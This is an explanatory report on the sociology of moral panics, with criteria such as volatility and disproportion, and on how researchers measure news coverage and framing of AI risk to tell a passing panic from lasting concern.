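# Indicators that separate passing panics from lasting concern about risk, applied to AI

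## Panic, lasting concern and the indicators used to tell them apart

A moral panic is a sudden, hostile and exaggerated public reaction to a group or practice that people see as a threat to their society's values. Concern is lasting when worry about a hazard stays well above its earlier level for years after the event that raised it. Sociologists have studied moral panics since the late 1960s, and their work provides indicators of panic and lasting concern. These are things researchers can count or code, such as the number of news reports or the answers to a repeated poll question. Some commentators describe worry about artificial intelligence (AI) as a panic, and others see it as a sensible response to a new danger. Researchers can use the indicators to check these descriptions, provided they are clear about what each one measures.

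### The mods and rockers

The classic case of a moral panic is the British reaction to two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, which Cohen (1972) studied in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. The groups first made national news at Easter 1964 in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. The weekend was cold and wet, shopkeepers were short of trade and the young visitors were bored. Some of them scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked a few beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested 97 people, and the damage came to about £513. On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading report, and the *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups".

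Cohen compared the coverage with court records, local reporting and his own fieldwork. Only 24 of those arrested at Clacton faced charges, and only about a tenth of the charges involved violence. One charge was for obtaining sevenpence of credit by fraud to buy an ice cream. Newspapers ran much the same headlines on later bank holidays, sometimes when very little had happened. By Whitsun 1966 the police at Clacton had walkie-talkies for a mods and rockers patrol, and the *Daily Mirror* reported that they had used them only to help two lost little boys. A few years later the public had almost forgotten both groups.

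Cohen drew a sequence from this history. People come to see a condition, episode or group as a threat to society's values, and the mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and then the trouble disappears, fades from view or gets worse. The public singles out and demonises the group at the centre as the cause of the trouble, making it what Cohen called a folk devil. In an introduction written thirty years later, he warned that calling a reaction a moral panic means people have exaggerated the extent or importance of what happened, not that nothing happened. He also held that a panic is temporary by definition, so "permanent moral panic" is a contradiction in terms.

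### Five criteria and their signs

Cohen described a process, and the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later provided a checklist in *Moral Panics*, first published in 1994. The second edition (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009) defines a moral panic as a scare about a real or supposed threat from folk devils, where "scare" implies that the fear exceeds the threat. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) lists Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria as concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility.

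Concern means that people worry more than they used to about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Critcher gives opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying as its signs, but these are not interchangeable. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, concedes that researchers who lack direct evidence of public involvement, such as boycotts or protests, have tended to use news coverage or new laws instead. Journalists and legislators are several steps removed from the general public, so a rise in headlines is rather poor evidence about anyone outside newsrooms.

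As hostility grows, the public comes to treat the culprit group as an enemy of respectable society, and neutral things take on a hostile meaning. In Cohen's case, a fur-collared anorak or a scooter was eventually enough to provoke a punitive reaction. A researcher can track hostility in the language of reports by counting how often they name a culprit group and noting the terms they use.

Consensus requires only that enough people, in society as a whole or in a sizeable part of it, agree that the threat is real, serious and the fault of the group. Polls can measure how many agree. The sign against consensus is organised opposition from rival claims-makers. A claims-maker is a person or organisation that publicly asserts that a problem exists and demands action, and the rivals assert that the problem does not exist or lies elsewhere.

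Disproportion is a reaction larger than a sober estimate of the danger would support. Goode and Ben-Yehuda base the concept of moral panic on it, but critics reject this criterion most often, arguing that alarm and danger have no common scale. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, offers some practical signs: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, words such as "plague" and "wildfire", and bills that would suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees. His test case is LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called it a greater danger than the Vietnam War. The following year the journal *Science* published a weak study that seemed to show that LSD damages chromosomes, and the news spread across the United States. A careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Goode objects that alcohol, which also causes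 delusions and is proven to harm the unborn, aroused no comparable outrage at the time, though he does not say that LSD was harmless.

Volatility, the suddenness with which concern rises and falls, is the easiest of the five to plot, but there seems to be no agreed point at which an episode has lasted too long to count as a panic. In Critcher's examples, the first British panic about "mugging" lasted 13 months in 1972–73, while an American campaign about missing children, which claimed that 1.5 million vanished every year, took off after a murder in 1981 and lost attention only from 1985, when journalists attacked its figures. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe the fall, which is half of the evidence, while concern is still high.

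### Alarms in a risk society

Moral panic research began with studies of delinquents and drug users, and it fits less well when the danger comes from a reactor or a chemical plant. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term risk society for a society preoccupied with hazards that its own science and industry produce. Beck (1986) argued that the growth of productive power had released such hazards on an unprecedented scale. A later lecture, *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006), described ecological and financial dangers as side effects, in contrast to terrorism, where somebody intends the catastrophe. For example, industry had used the refrigerant gases known as CFCs for some forty years before two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed in 1974 that these gases destroy the ozone layer. No one had meant any harm, only scientists could detect the problem, and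 the public could not have known when such an alarm would come.

In a 2001 article, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar contrasted alarms of this type with moral panics. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) summarises the article in detail. In a moral panic, powerful groups define the problem from above and blame settles on a folk devil. In a risk society, pressure is more likely to come from the grassroots, the argument depends on scientific questions that none of the parties can settle, and the powerful may be among the accused, as they were over nuclear power. Blame passes from one institution to another and tends to settle on the routine practices of a faceless corporate body. Because the harm lies in the future, nobody can yet establish whether the warnings exaggerate it. Critcher adds that the hazards are global and lack definitive solutions, whereas a panic usually has a remedy that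 seems workable.

Real cases can mix the two patterns. Cavanagh examined British alarm about the internet between 1995 and 2000 and found an unmistakable folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, in newspapers that also blamed internet companies and foreign governments for failing to act.

### Does the concern last, and is it justified?

Someone who calls a worry "just a panic" usually means both that it will pass and that it has little basis. The first claim is about volatility and the second is about disproportion. History has examples of every combination, including well-founded worries that passed quickly and exaggerated ones that lasted.

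Concern about the mods and rockers was brief and far larger than the damage warranted. The European witch-craze of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had no basis, but it lasted for generations. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, counts it as a moral panic and regards it as entirely delusional, although it lasted so long that it hardly qualifies as a panic on Cohen's definition.

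Concern can also be short-lived when the danger is undeniably real. Cohen gives the example of the killing in Bosnia and Rwanda in the 1990s, when journalists tried to hold the public's attention but audiences looked away, even when they believed the story was important. Child abuse supplies the remaining combination, a grave harm that has kept the attention of the public and of governments for decades. Garland notes, however, that panic and rational reaction are hard to separate in its history. The British scare of the early 1990s about satanic ritual abuse, which seems to have had no foundation, broke out within this well-founded concern. A researcher who looked only at those few years would have found a panic rather than the lasting concern visible over the whole period.

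Whether a fear was "justified" should be judged by what a sober estimate would have supported on the evidence available at the time. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated a quarter of the population before abandoning the programme as unnecessary. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list the episode among exaggerated fears. But the officials had to decide before they knew how the outbreak would develop, and a danger may be worth preparing for even if it never arrives.

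### The indicators

The table sets out what one would expect to see in each case. In the table, a frame is the angle from which a report presents an issue. It suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. For example, a person can tell a pollster that AI is very worrying and still rank it below rent and hospitals.

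| Indicator | Expected of a panic | Expected of a lasting concern | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of news coverage | Steep rise, then a fall to the old level | Raised level that persists between peaks | Does it last? (media attention only) |
| Frames and wording | Stereotyped offenders, extreme cases, words such as "plague" | Technical dispute, failing institutions, competing remedies | Mainly the type of alarm; a hint on justification |
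| Worry in repeated polls | Jump after an event, then a return | Above its old level for years | Does it last? |
| Salience | Brief spell near the top of the list | A steady place, possibly a low one | Does it last? |
| Agreement | Broad, with little organised opposition | Open dispute, including among experts | Neither, taken alone |
| Claims-makers | Officials, editors and moral campaigners | Scientists and grassroots groups | Mainly the type of alarm; a hint on justification |
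| Blame | Settles on a folk devil | Passes between companies, regulators and governments | The type of alarm |
| Government action | Quick and often symbolic | Continues through agencies, budgets and revised laws | Does it last? (official response only) |
| Disproportion | Claims exceed the evidence | No fixed reading | Is it justified? |

The third column uses Ungar's readings on claims-makers and blame as signs of lasting concern, which assumes that alarms about technological hazards last longer than alarms about delinquents. Ungar contrasted these two kinds of alarm but did not classify them by how long they last. The assumption is plausible because the hazard usually remains after news coverage fades, but only a comparison of past cases could confirm it.

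Coverage, polls and government action measure duration more directly, but each measures the duration of something different. In 1910 the United States Congress passed the Mann Act during a scare about "white slavery", the supposed kidnapping of women into prostitution. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody found a single case during the scare. The act is still law, which is evidence that a government response can outlast the fear that produced it, but not that the fear had a basis.

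Agreement is the most awkward indicator, because Goode and Ben-Yehuda treat wide agreement as a mark of panic, but we would also expect it about an obvious and serious danger. Asking whether the people raising the alarm are experts does not help much either. A warning from someone who studies the hazard deserves more weight than one from a newspaper editor, but the chromosome scare began in *Science*. Only disproportion bears directly on whether concern is justified, and using it requires an estimate of the danger that is independent of the alarm.

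### Three strands of concern about AI

AI risk concern is public worry about AI, and it has three strands. The first is the fear that AI systems will act outside human control, with human extinction as the worst outcome. The second is the fear of job loss, either one's own or across the economy. The third is worry about present harms, including misuse by criminals, biased decisions about people, and false information. A poll question about "AI" in general measures all three together. The strands also differ in how far anyone can check the danger. An auditor can examine the record of a biased loan decision, but there are no past cases against which to check a forecast of extinction.

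The main public events from 2015 to 2026 include the following.

- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial; Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk sign it.
- **May 2016:** The news organisation ProPublica reports racial bias in software that American courts use to predict reoffending.
- **February 2019:** The AI company OpenAI holds back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, citing fears of misuse.
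- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- **March and May 2023:** An open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems; two months later the heads of leading AI companies sign a statement on the risk of extinction.
- **September 2023:** Hollywood screenwriters end a strike of nearly five months with a contract that limits the use of AI.
- **November 2023:** Governments including those of the United States and China sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.
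- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park.

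## How much the media cover the danger, and for how long

News coverage is the indicator with the longest record, because newspaper archives go back much further than regular polling about AI. But coverage is easy to miscount, and two researchers measuring "coverage of AI risk" over the same years can find quite different trends because they searched different newspapers for different words.

### Counting articles

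The researcher first has to choose outlets, and a news database can include much that few people would call news. For *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Xian, Li and colleagues gathered English-language articles about large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, from 703 outlets. Two services that distribute company press releases, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied 3,076 of the final 24,827 articles, about one in eight, while *The New York Times* supplied 128. The mix of countries matters too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles about AI risks from six countries, but almost two thirds come from the United States, so the total could rise because of American coverage alone.

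The choice of search terms affects which articles are counted. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* uses forty terms, among them "self-driving car", "weapons system" and "virtual reality". A list that long misses little, but it can let in unrelated articles about missiles and gaming headsets. A short list can miss relevant articles. The collection behind *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) includes more than a hundred articles that name ChatGPT but never mention AI, and a search for "AI" alone would have missed them. Some terms also have other meanings. Xian and colleagues searched for PaLM, a Google model, and also required the word "Google" to exclude articles about palms. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted "AI" only in capitals because Ai is also a surname, and left out "LLM" because it can mean a law degree.

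Researchers can measure coverage using editors' classifications instead of keywords. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) uses 22,230 articles that ten technology sites filed on their own AI pages between 2006 and July 2024. This avoids guessing which words identify an article about AI, but each site's count begins only when the site opens an AI page, and it rises whenever editors decide to file more articles there. The number of articles in this collection jumps in 2016, and a change in filing habits may explain some of the increase.

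Xian and colleagues started with 38,199 articles, then removed about a third because they were duplicates, false hits or in other languages. Whether to remove duplicates depends on what a researcher wants to measure. If twenty newspapers print the same agency report, a researcher interested in what journalists choose to write should count it once, but one interested in what the public sees should probably count it twenty times.

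The last step is to divide AI coverage by everything the outlets published. A newspaper that doubles its output will publish more about AI even if its editors are no more interested in it than before. Shen divides by the 387,051 articles that *The Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025.

### "AI" and "AI" with extinction

All of this yields a count of articles about AI, most of which are not about danger. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted Swedish articles by whether their main argument concerned a long-term risk such as extinction, a short-term risk, or neither. Most concerned neither. From January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, articles on short-term risk rose sharply, while articles on long-term risk rose only modestly. A graph of all Swedish coverage of AI would show a steep climb, which readers could easily mistake for alarm about extinction.

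A narrower search returns far fewer articles and shows a different pattern over time. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the newspaper database Nexis in June 2023 for "existential risk" together with AI. The search returned just over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Xian and colleagues found more than ten times as many articles on large language models in under six years, although they used a different database. The number of articles in Nerlich's search began to rise around 2017, but the subject became a major talking point only in the spring of 2023.

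The narrow search includes some articles that don't warn of danger and can miss others that do. The earliest British article that Nerlich found, from 2007, previews a television series in which the physicist Michio Kaku looks forward to "the age of scientific mastery". The sentence that AI company heads signed in May 2023 uses the phrase "the risk of extinction", not "existential risk", so the search would miss a report that quoted only that sentence. To count carefully, researchers would need to search for several phrases and have people read a sample of the results.

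The choice of denominator matters even more here. Suppose that AI coverage grows sixfold while the share of AI articles that mention extinction stays at one in fifty. The number of articles mentioning extinction also grows sixfold, although journalists writing about AI are no more likely to raise the subject. Counting these articles as a share of a newspaper's whole output shows how much of the danger its readers see, while counting them as a share of its AI articles shows whether talk about AI has become more alarmed. Studies rarely report both figures.

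### What shape to expect

The best-known model of how attention rises and falls is the issue-attention cycle, which the American economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1972, with the environment as his main example. It has five stages. In the first, a problem worries specialists but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged or bored and another issue arrives. In the fifth, attention stays low for a long time but occasionally revives.

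Downs thought an issue that had been through the cycle would usually keep more attention than it had at the start, partly because the agencies and programmes founded at the height of the alarm would still be at work. He would therefore predict a fall from the peak even for a real and unsolved problem, so a fall is not by itself a sign of panic.

*When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) reviews the main concepts in journalism research on peaks in coverage. In a news wave, one key event leads journalists to report similar events that they would otherwise have ignored. The Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman used the term media hype in 2005 for a wave in which coverage produces more coverage. The American political scientist Amber Boydstun and colleagues described media storms in 2014 as sudden surges in which a single item takes up a large part of the news agenda for a time. The two main explanations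 for such storms are that editors lower the threshold for what counts as newsworthy once a subject is hot, and that outlets copy each other, especially when a rival moves into a field they regard as their own.

The coverage of AI in spring 2023 is a likely example of outlets copying one another. Techdirt's *2023*, a retrospective on that year's coverage, describes a "headline competition" over AI doom that reached the cover of *Time* in June with the words "The End of Humanity". Techdirt regards the episode as a panic, so its choice of examples is not neutral. Still, journalists are familiar with such copying. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* describes a "swarming effect" in which a subject fills journalists' social media feeds and they come to feel that the whole world is discussing it.

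Media coverage can surge over a trivial subject or a grave one. The models explain why coverage rises so steeply, but telling a passing panic from a lasting concern requires looking at how much coverage remains after the surge.

### Persistence and floor ratio

Two ratios measure how much coverage remains after a peak. Persistence is average monthly coverage 13 to 24 months after the peak, divided by coverage in the peak month. The floor ratio is average monthly coverage in the same period, divided by average monthly coverage before the rise began. Waiting a year keeps the end of the surge out of the later average, and averaging over twelve months evens out the effect of seasonal events such as annual summits.

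The following cases are invented. In each, newspapers publish 10 articles a month about some danger before a sudden rise.

| Invented case | Before | Peak month | 13–24 months later | Persistence | Floor ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage fades | 10 | 200 | 12 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Coverage settles at a high level | 10 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Same level after a bigger storm | 10 | 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 | 8 |

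The first case looks like a panic, since coverage has almost returned to its old level. In the second, journalists still write eight times as much about the danger as they used to, long after the peak. The third case shows why both ratios are needed. Persistence is nearly as low as in the first case, but only because the peak was so high, and the floor ratio is as high as in the second. When the two ratios conflict, the floor ratio deserves more weight, because lasting concern depends on how attention compares with its old level.

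Neither measure has an accepted threshold. A floor ratio of 1.2 is close to no change and a ratio of 8 is clearly a change, but nobody has established where between them lasting attention begins. The ratios also assume a single peak with a quiet period before and after it, and they cannot be calculated until two years after the peak.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tracked thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. They searched every article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which came to just over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and marked specific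 hopes and fears. Fast and Horvitz then grouped the relevant paragraphs by article and divided the number of articles in each year by the newspaper's total output.

Coverage of AI fell from 1987, when the field entered a slump known as the "AI winter", and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not establish why, though the rise followed renewed success with neural networks and a front-page report on a meeting of AI researchers about the field's long-term future. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and the numbers of both rose after 2009. That ratio is approximate because the workers who rated the articles agreed less often about optimism (70 per cent) than about relevance (97 per cent).

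In Fast and Horvitz's study, the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. But the study found only 231 mentions in three decades, and it counted a paragraph if just one of three workers marked it. Fast and Horvitz tested that rule on a different fear, the military use of AI, and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes removed those errors but missed 41 per cent of the true cases. The lenient rule probably exaggerates how common the fear was at any one time, but there is no obvious reason why it would produce a rising trend. Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar trend.

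The amount of coverage alone can't show whether a panic has ended. Coverage of AI fell after 1987 because the technology had disappointed people. The most common complaint about AI at the time was that it had failed to deliver, and that complaint peaked in 1988. There was no great alarm to subside, but someone who looked only at the amount of coverage could have mistaken the slump for the end of a panic.

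### From ChatGPT to 2026

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 produced the sharpest jump in AI coverage on record. In the outlets studied in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, the monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before the release to 842 after it. The size of the jump varied widely by outlet. BuzzFeed published about three times as much as before, while only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the release.

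For the years since then, the best continuous series is Shen's, which counts articles in *The Wall Street Journal* that contain at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty. These articles rose from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, a 25-fold increase that was especially steep after 2022. The trend was still upward when the series ended, which does not fit a single burst of alarm in 2023 but also leaves no peak from which to calculate persistence.

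The 7.70 per cent is nevertheless a generous count, because the risk words include "threat", "fear" and "crisis", which can turn up in an article about share prices that mentions AI in passing. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics by computer and examined the 20 most typical articles in each. Four topics had three or fewer articles that actually discussed harm from AI. Shen dropped these topics from the later analysis, but the yearly shares still include them because they come from the keyword search. Extinction is hard to find in the series. When Shen matched the remaining topics to a standard list of AI risks, the category covering the safety and failure of AI systems received no weight. One headline in the sample does report a leading AI scientist's fear of extinction, but the method keeps only the strongest matches for each topic, and extinction never dominated one.

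Television coverage may have followed a different course. In April 2024 The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported that OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news, while Shen's series for *The Wall Street Journal* was heading for new highs. OpenAI's name is a poor measure of AI coverage, because broadcasters could have gone on discussing AI without mentioning the company. Even so, a business newspaper might keep covering a subject for its specialist readers after general audiences have lost interest, and data from that newspaper would not show the loss.

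Separate studies also can't be joined to get a longer curve, because their sources and search rules differ. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, an average of about 1,715 a month. That is roughly double the 842 articles a month found in another study after ChatGPT's release, but the different sources and search rules could account for the entire gap.

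No published data series seems to track media coverage of extinction risk alone through 2024, 2025 and 2026, but two sources suggest that the subject keeps coming back. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which is critical of warnings about extinction, describes their "dramatic resurgence" in 2025 and names the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported an "online panic" after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post. Axios was describing attention on the internet, and neither source counts articles.

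These reports suggest at least three surges, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but the measure is designed for a single peak. If coverage peaked in May 2023, persistence would depend on coverage from June 2024 to May 2025. That period ends before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out and more than a year before Coxon's post, so the subject could be scored as a faded panic shortly before it returned. Repeated surges could fit the twilight stage that Downs described, a string of separate panics, or a concern that never went away. The level of coverage between the surges would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the published counts don't include it.

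### Growth without alarm

Even a perfect count of coverage would be hard to interpret, because AI is a growing industry that produces news whether or not anyone is afraid of it. This difficulty did not arise with the mods and rockers, who had no companies promoting them. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found both a strong increase in the volume of coverage and a largely positive tone. The content of the articles is a separate indicator, but much of the rise is clearly business news.

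The label "AI" has also spread. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, observe that entrepreneurs and journalists use it to attract attention to their work. If a company renames its old software "AI", a keyword search will find more articles about AI even though neither the software nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

One way to judge coverage of AI harm is to compare it with coverage of AI in general. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents, such as a fraud committed with a cloned voice. According to an OECD presentation of the data, the number of incidents keeps rising, but their share of all AI-related events in the news has stayed about the same. On that evidence, the rising number is no sign of growing alarm, because AI news as a whole has grown about as fast.

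The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Although the overall share is stable, some themes have taken a growing part of the coverage, others have come and gone, and others have declined. A researcher who wants to know whether concern lasts would have to follow each theme separately, because a new scare about one harm can offset a fading scare about another in the total.

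The monitor alone also cannot show that coverage is feeding on itself, as in Vasterman's idea of media hype. That requires comparing coverage with the number of events, and the OECD learns of the events from the news. If journalists start to report more minor incidents, the monitor will record more incidents even if no more occur. Cohen could compare the headlines about Clacton with court records, which were independent of the newspapers. A similar test for AI would need a record of harms that does not depend on journalists.

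## How the media describe the danger

Two newspapers can give an AI story the same amount of space but leave their readers with very different ideas of the danger, because they report it with different frames, or angles. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) quotes a widely used definition by the American communication scholar Robert Entman, in which a frame can suggest a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy.

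A frame is the way an article presents its topic. A journalist can present facial recognition, for example, as a way to catch criminals or as a threat to privacy, and one article can contain both frames.

### A panic headline and a risk headline

Critcher lists three processes that Cohen found in the press coverage of the mods and rockers. Journalists exaggerated and distorted what had happened, predicted dire consequences if nobody acted, and turned the names of the groups into symbols of threat. The word "mugging" later worked similarly in Britain. It evoked young black men who might attack anyone at any time, and hardly described a particular offence. Panic reports also tend to suggest that "it's not just this", presenting one incident as a symptom of general moral decline. Cohen noted that such coverage can leave behind a diffuse anxiety, summed up as "where will it end?".

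In risk reporting, one would expect to read how likely the harm is, how sure anyone can be, where experts disagree and what regulators might do. Suppose a survey suggests that chatbots write one school essay in ten. Two invented headlines could report it as follows:

- "Chatbot cheats are rotting our schools, and it won't stop there"
- "One essay in ten may be AI-written, but experts dispute figure as exam board reviews rules"

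| What the coder looks for | First headline | Second headline |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Moral decay in schools | An uncertain amount of AI-written work |
| Cause | "Chatbot cheats", a stereotyped villain | Not stated |
| Moral judgement | "Rotting" | None |
| Remedy | None | A review of the rules |
| Probability | None | "One in ten", "may" |
| Expert disagreement | None | "Experts dispute figure" |
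| Wider decline | "It won't stop there" | None |

Real headlines usually mix features of panic and lasting concern. "AI could wipe out humanity, scientists warn" predicts a catastrophe, as a panic headline would, but it also contains the word "could", cites scientists and has no villain. Scoring each feature separately therefore makes more sense than classifying the whole headline as one type or the other. How calm or lurid a report sounds is also a poor guide to whether its warning is correct.

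### Coding by hand and by software

To code frames by hand, researchers write a list of questions, train several people to answer them in the same way, and have them read each article. Chuan and colleagues found 2,485 articles mentioning artificial intelligence in five American newspapers and sampled 399 of them, in proportion to the number from each newspaper and year. Three graduate students recorded which risks and benefits each article mentioned, and how specifically.

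Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, derived their frames from the articles they studied, because a list drawn up in advance can miss unexpected ones. They read 1,039 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and grouped similar passages until they had ten frames. These range from "Gate to heaven", in which machines free people from work, to "Frankenstein monster", in which humans have lost control. Two neutral frames in the middle, on uncertainty and ethics, come closest to risk reporting. The labels can mislead, because the "Frankenstein monster" frame was especially common in articles about work, where people often stood to lose a job rather than their lives.

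Software can handle many more articles than human readers can. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used a program to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The researchers then named each group after looking at its ten leading words, so a group with "patient", "cancer" and "hospital" became "A.I. & Healthcare". That label identifies a topic, but it doesn't show whether an article presents AI as a cure or as a source of misdiagnosis.

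*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* makes this criticism and uses a method from linguistics instead. Linguists use "semantic frame" in a narrower sense, to mean a type of situation that a word calls to mind and the roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, implies someone who warns and something they warn about. A program labels these situations and roles in every sentence that mentions AI, so it can distinguish artists warning about AI from an AI system warning a driver about ice.

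Researchers can also have a large language model read the articles. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI described in an article and then sort the summaries into categories of risk. This method shows which dangers journalists write about, but less about how they frame them. For example, an article announcing that AI will destroy millions of jobs would count as economic risk, and so would one in which economists argue about whether it might.

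### Why studies of tone disagree

For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen hand-coded articles from three American daily newspapers for the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. The table shows their result alongside those of the other studies that measured tone.

| Study | Outlets and period | Articles | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cools and colleagues | Two US newspapers, 1985–2020 | 1,039 | By hand | More optimistic than pessimistic overall |
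| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, January 2009 to September 2018 | 399 | By hand | Benefits in 52.9%, risks in 47.6% |
| Nguyen and Hekman | *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired*, *Gizmodo*, January 2010 to May 2021 | 3,098 | Software | 54.9% mention a data risk; more critical over time |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 | By hand | Benefits dominate in 46%, costs in 37% |
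| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | 18 popular news sites, May 2022 to May 2023 | 5,846 | Software, with a sample checked by hand | Danger terms in 37.7% before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |

The results in this table could support the claim that journalists like AI or the claim that they fear it, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of outlets. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, *The Wall Street Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and benefits dominated in 58 per cent of them. Without that newspaper the result reverses, with costs dominating in about 46 per cent of the remaining articles and benefits in about 34 per cent. Nguyen and Hekman likewise found the technology sites *Wired* and *Gizmodo* slightly more positive than the two general newspapers.

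The period studied also matters, because a ten-year average can hide a change at the end. Chuan and colleagues found that the share of articles dealing with ethics rose from 8.1 per cent in 2017 to 26.8 per cent in 2018. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year that fell in a lull, when the usual complaint was that AI did not work very well. More than half of the 208 articles they examined mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned a fear of massive job losses.

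Media coverage of AI became more alarmed after the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* had two people judge the role AI played in 200 sentences with danger terms from before the release and 200 from after it. Both judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35 and 31 per cent) and about two thirds of the later ones (64 and 67.5 per cent). Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 and 16 per cent of the sentences to 28 and 30.5 per cent.

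The rise from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent in the table may be partly due to articles mentioning AI more often after the release, an average of 11.8 times instead of 8.8. The program reads only sentences that mention AI, so each article had more chances to contain at least one danger term. But danger terms also grew as a share of all the semantic frames in those sentences, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, so the extra mentions cannot explain the whole rise.

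A study's search rules also affect the tone it finds. Chuan and colleagues accepted any article that mentioned artificial intelligence, and 29 per cent of their sample discussed neither risks nor benefits. Vicsek and colleagues required AI to appear in the headline or first paragraph, which excludes passing mentions. Cools and colleagues also searched for "automation", which brings in decades of articles about factories and employment.

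Finally, some studies measure sentiment, the emotional tone of the words, and others measure frames. A report that AI detects tumours early is full of words about illness, so software may score it as negative although the news is good. In most of the sentences from before ChatGPT, the danger did not come from AI, which shows how large this problem can be. Word lists have a similar weakness. Nguyen and Hekman treated the word "privacy" as a sign of surveillance risk, but the word could also appear in praise of a secure phone.

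A related dispute, over whether journalists "hype" AI, is partly about what the word means. Vicsek and colleagues use "hype" only for grandiose hopes combined with rising attention, and by that definition they found little of it. Other scholars include exaggerated fears. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found more tension and uncertainty than simple enthusiasm, and a recurring message that AI will inevitably transform society in ways nobody can foresee. Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable serves the technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

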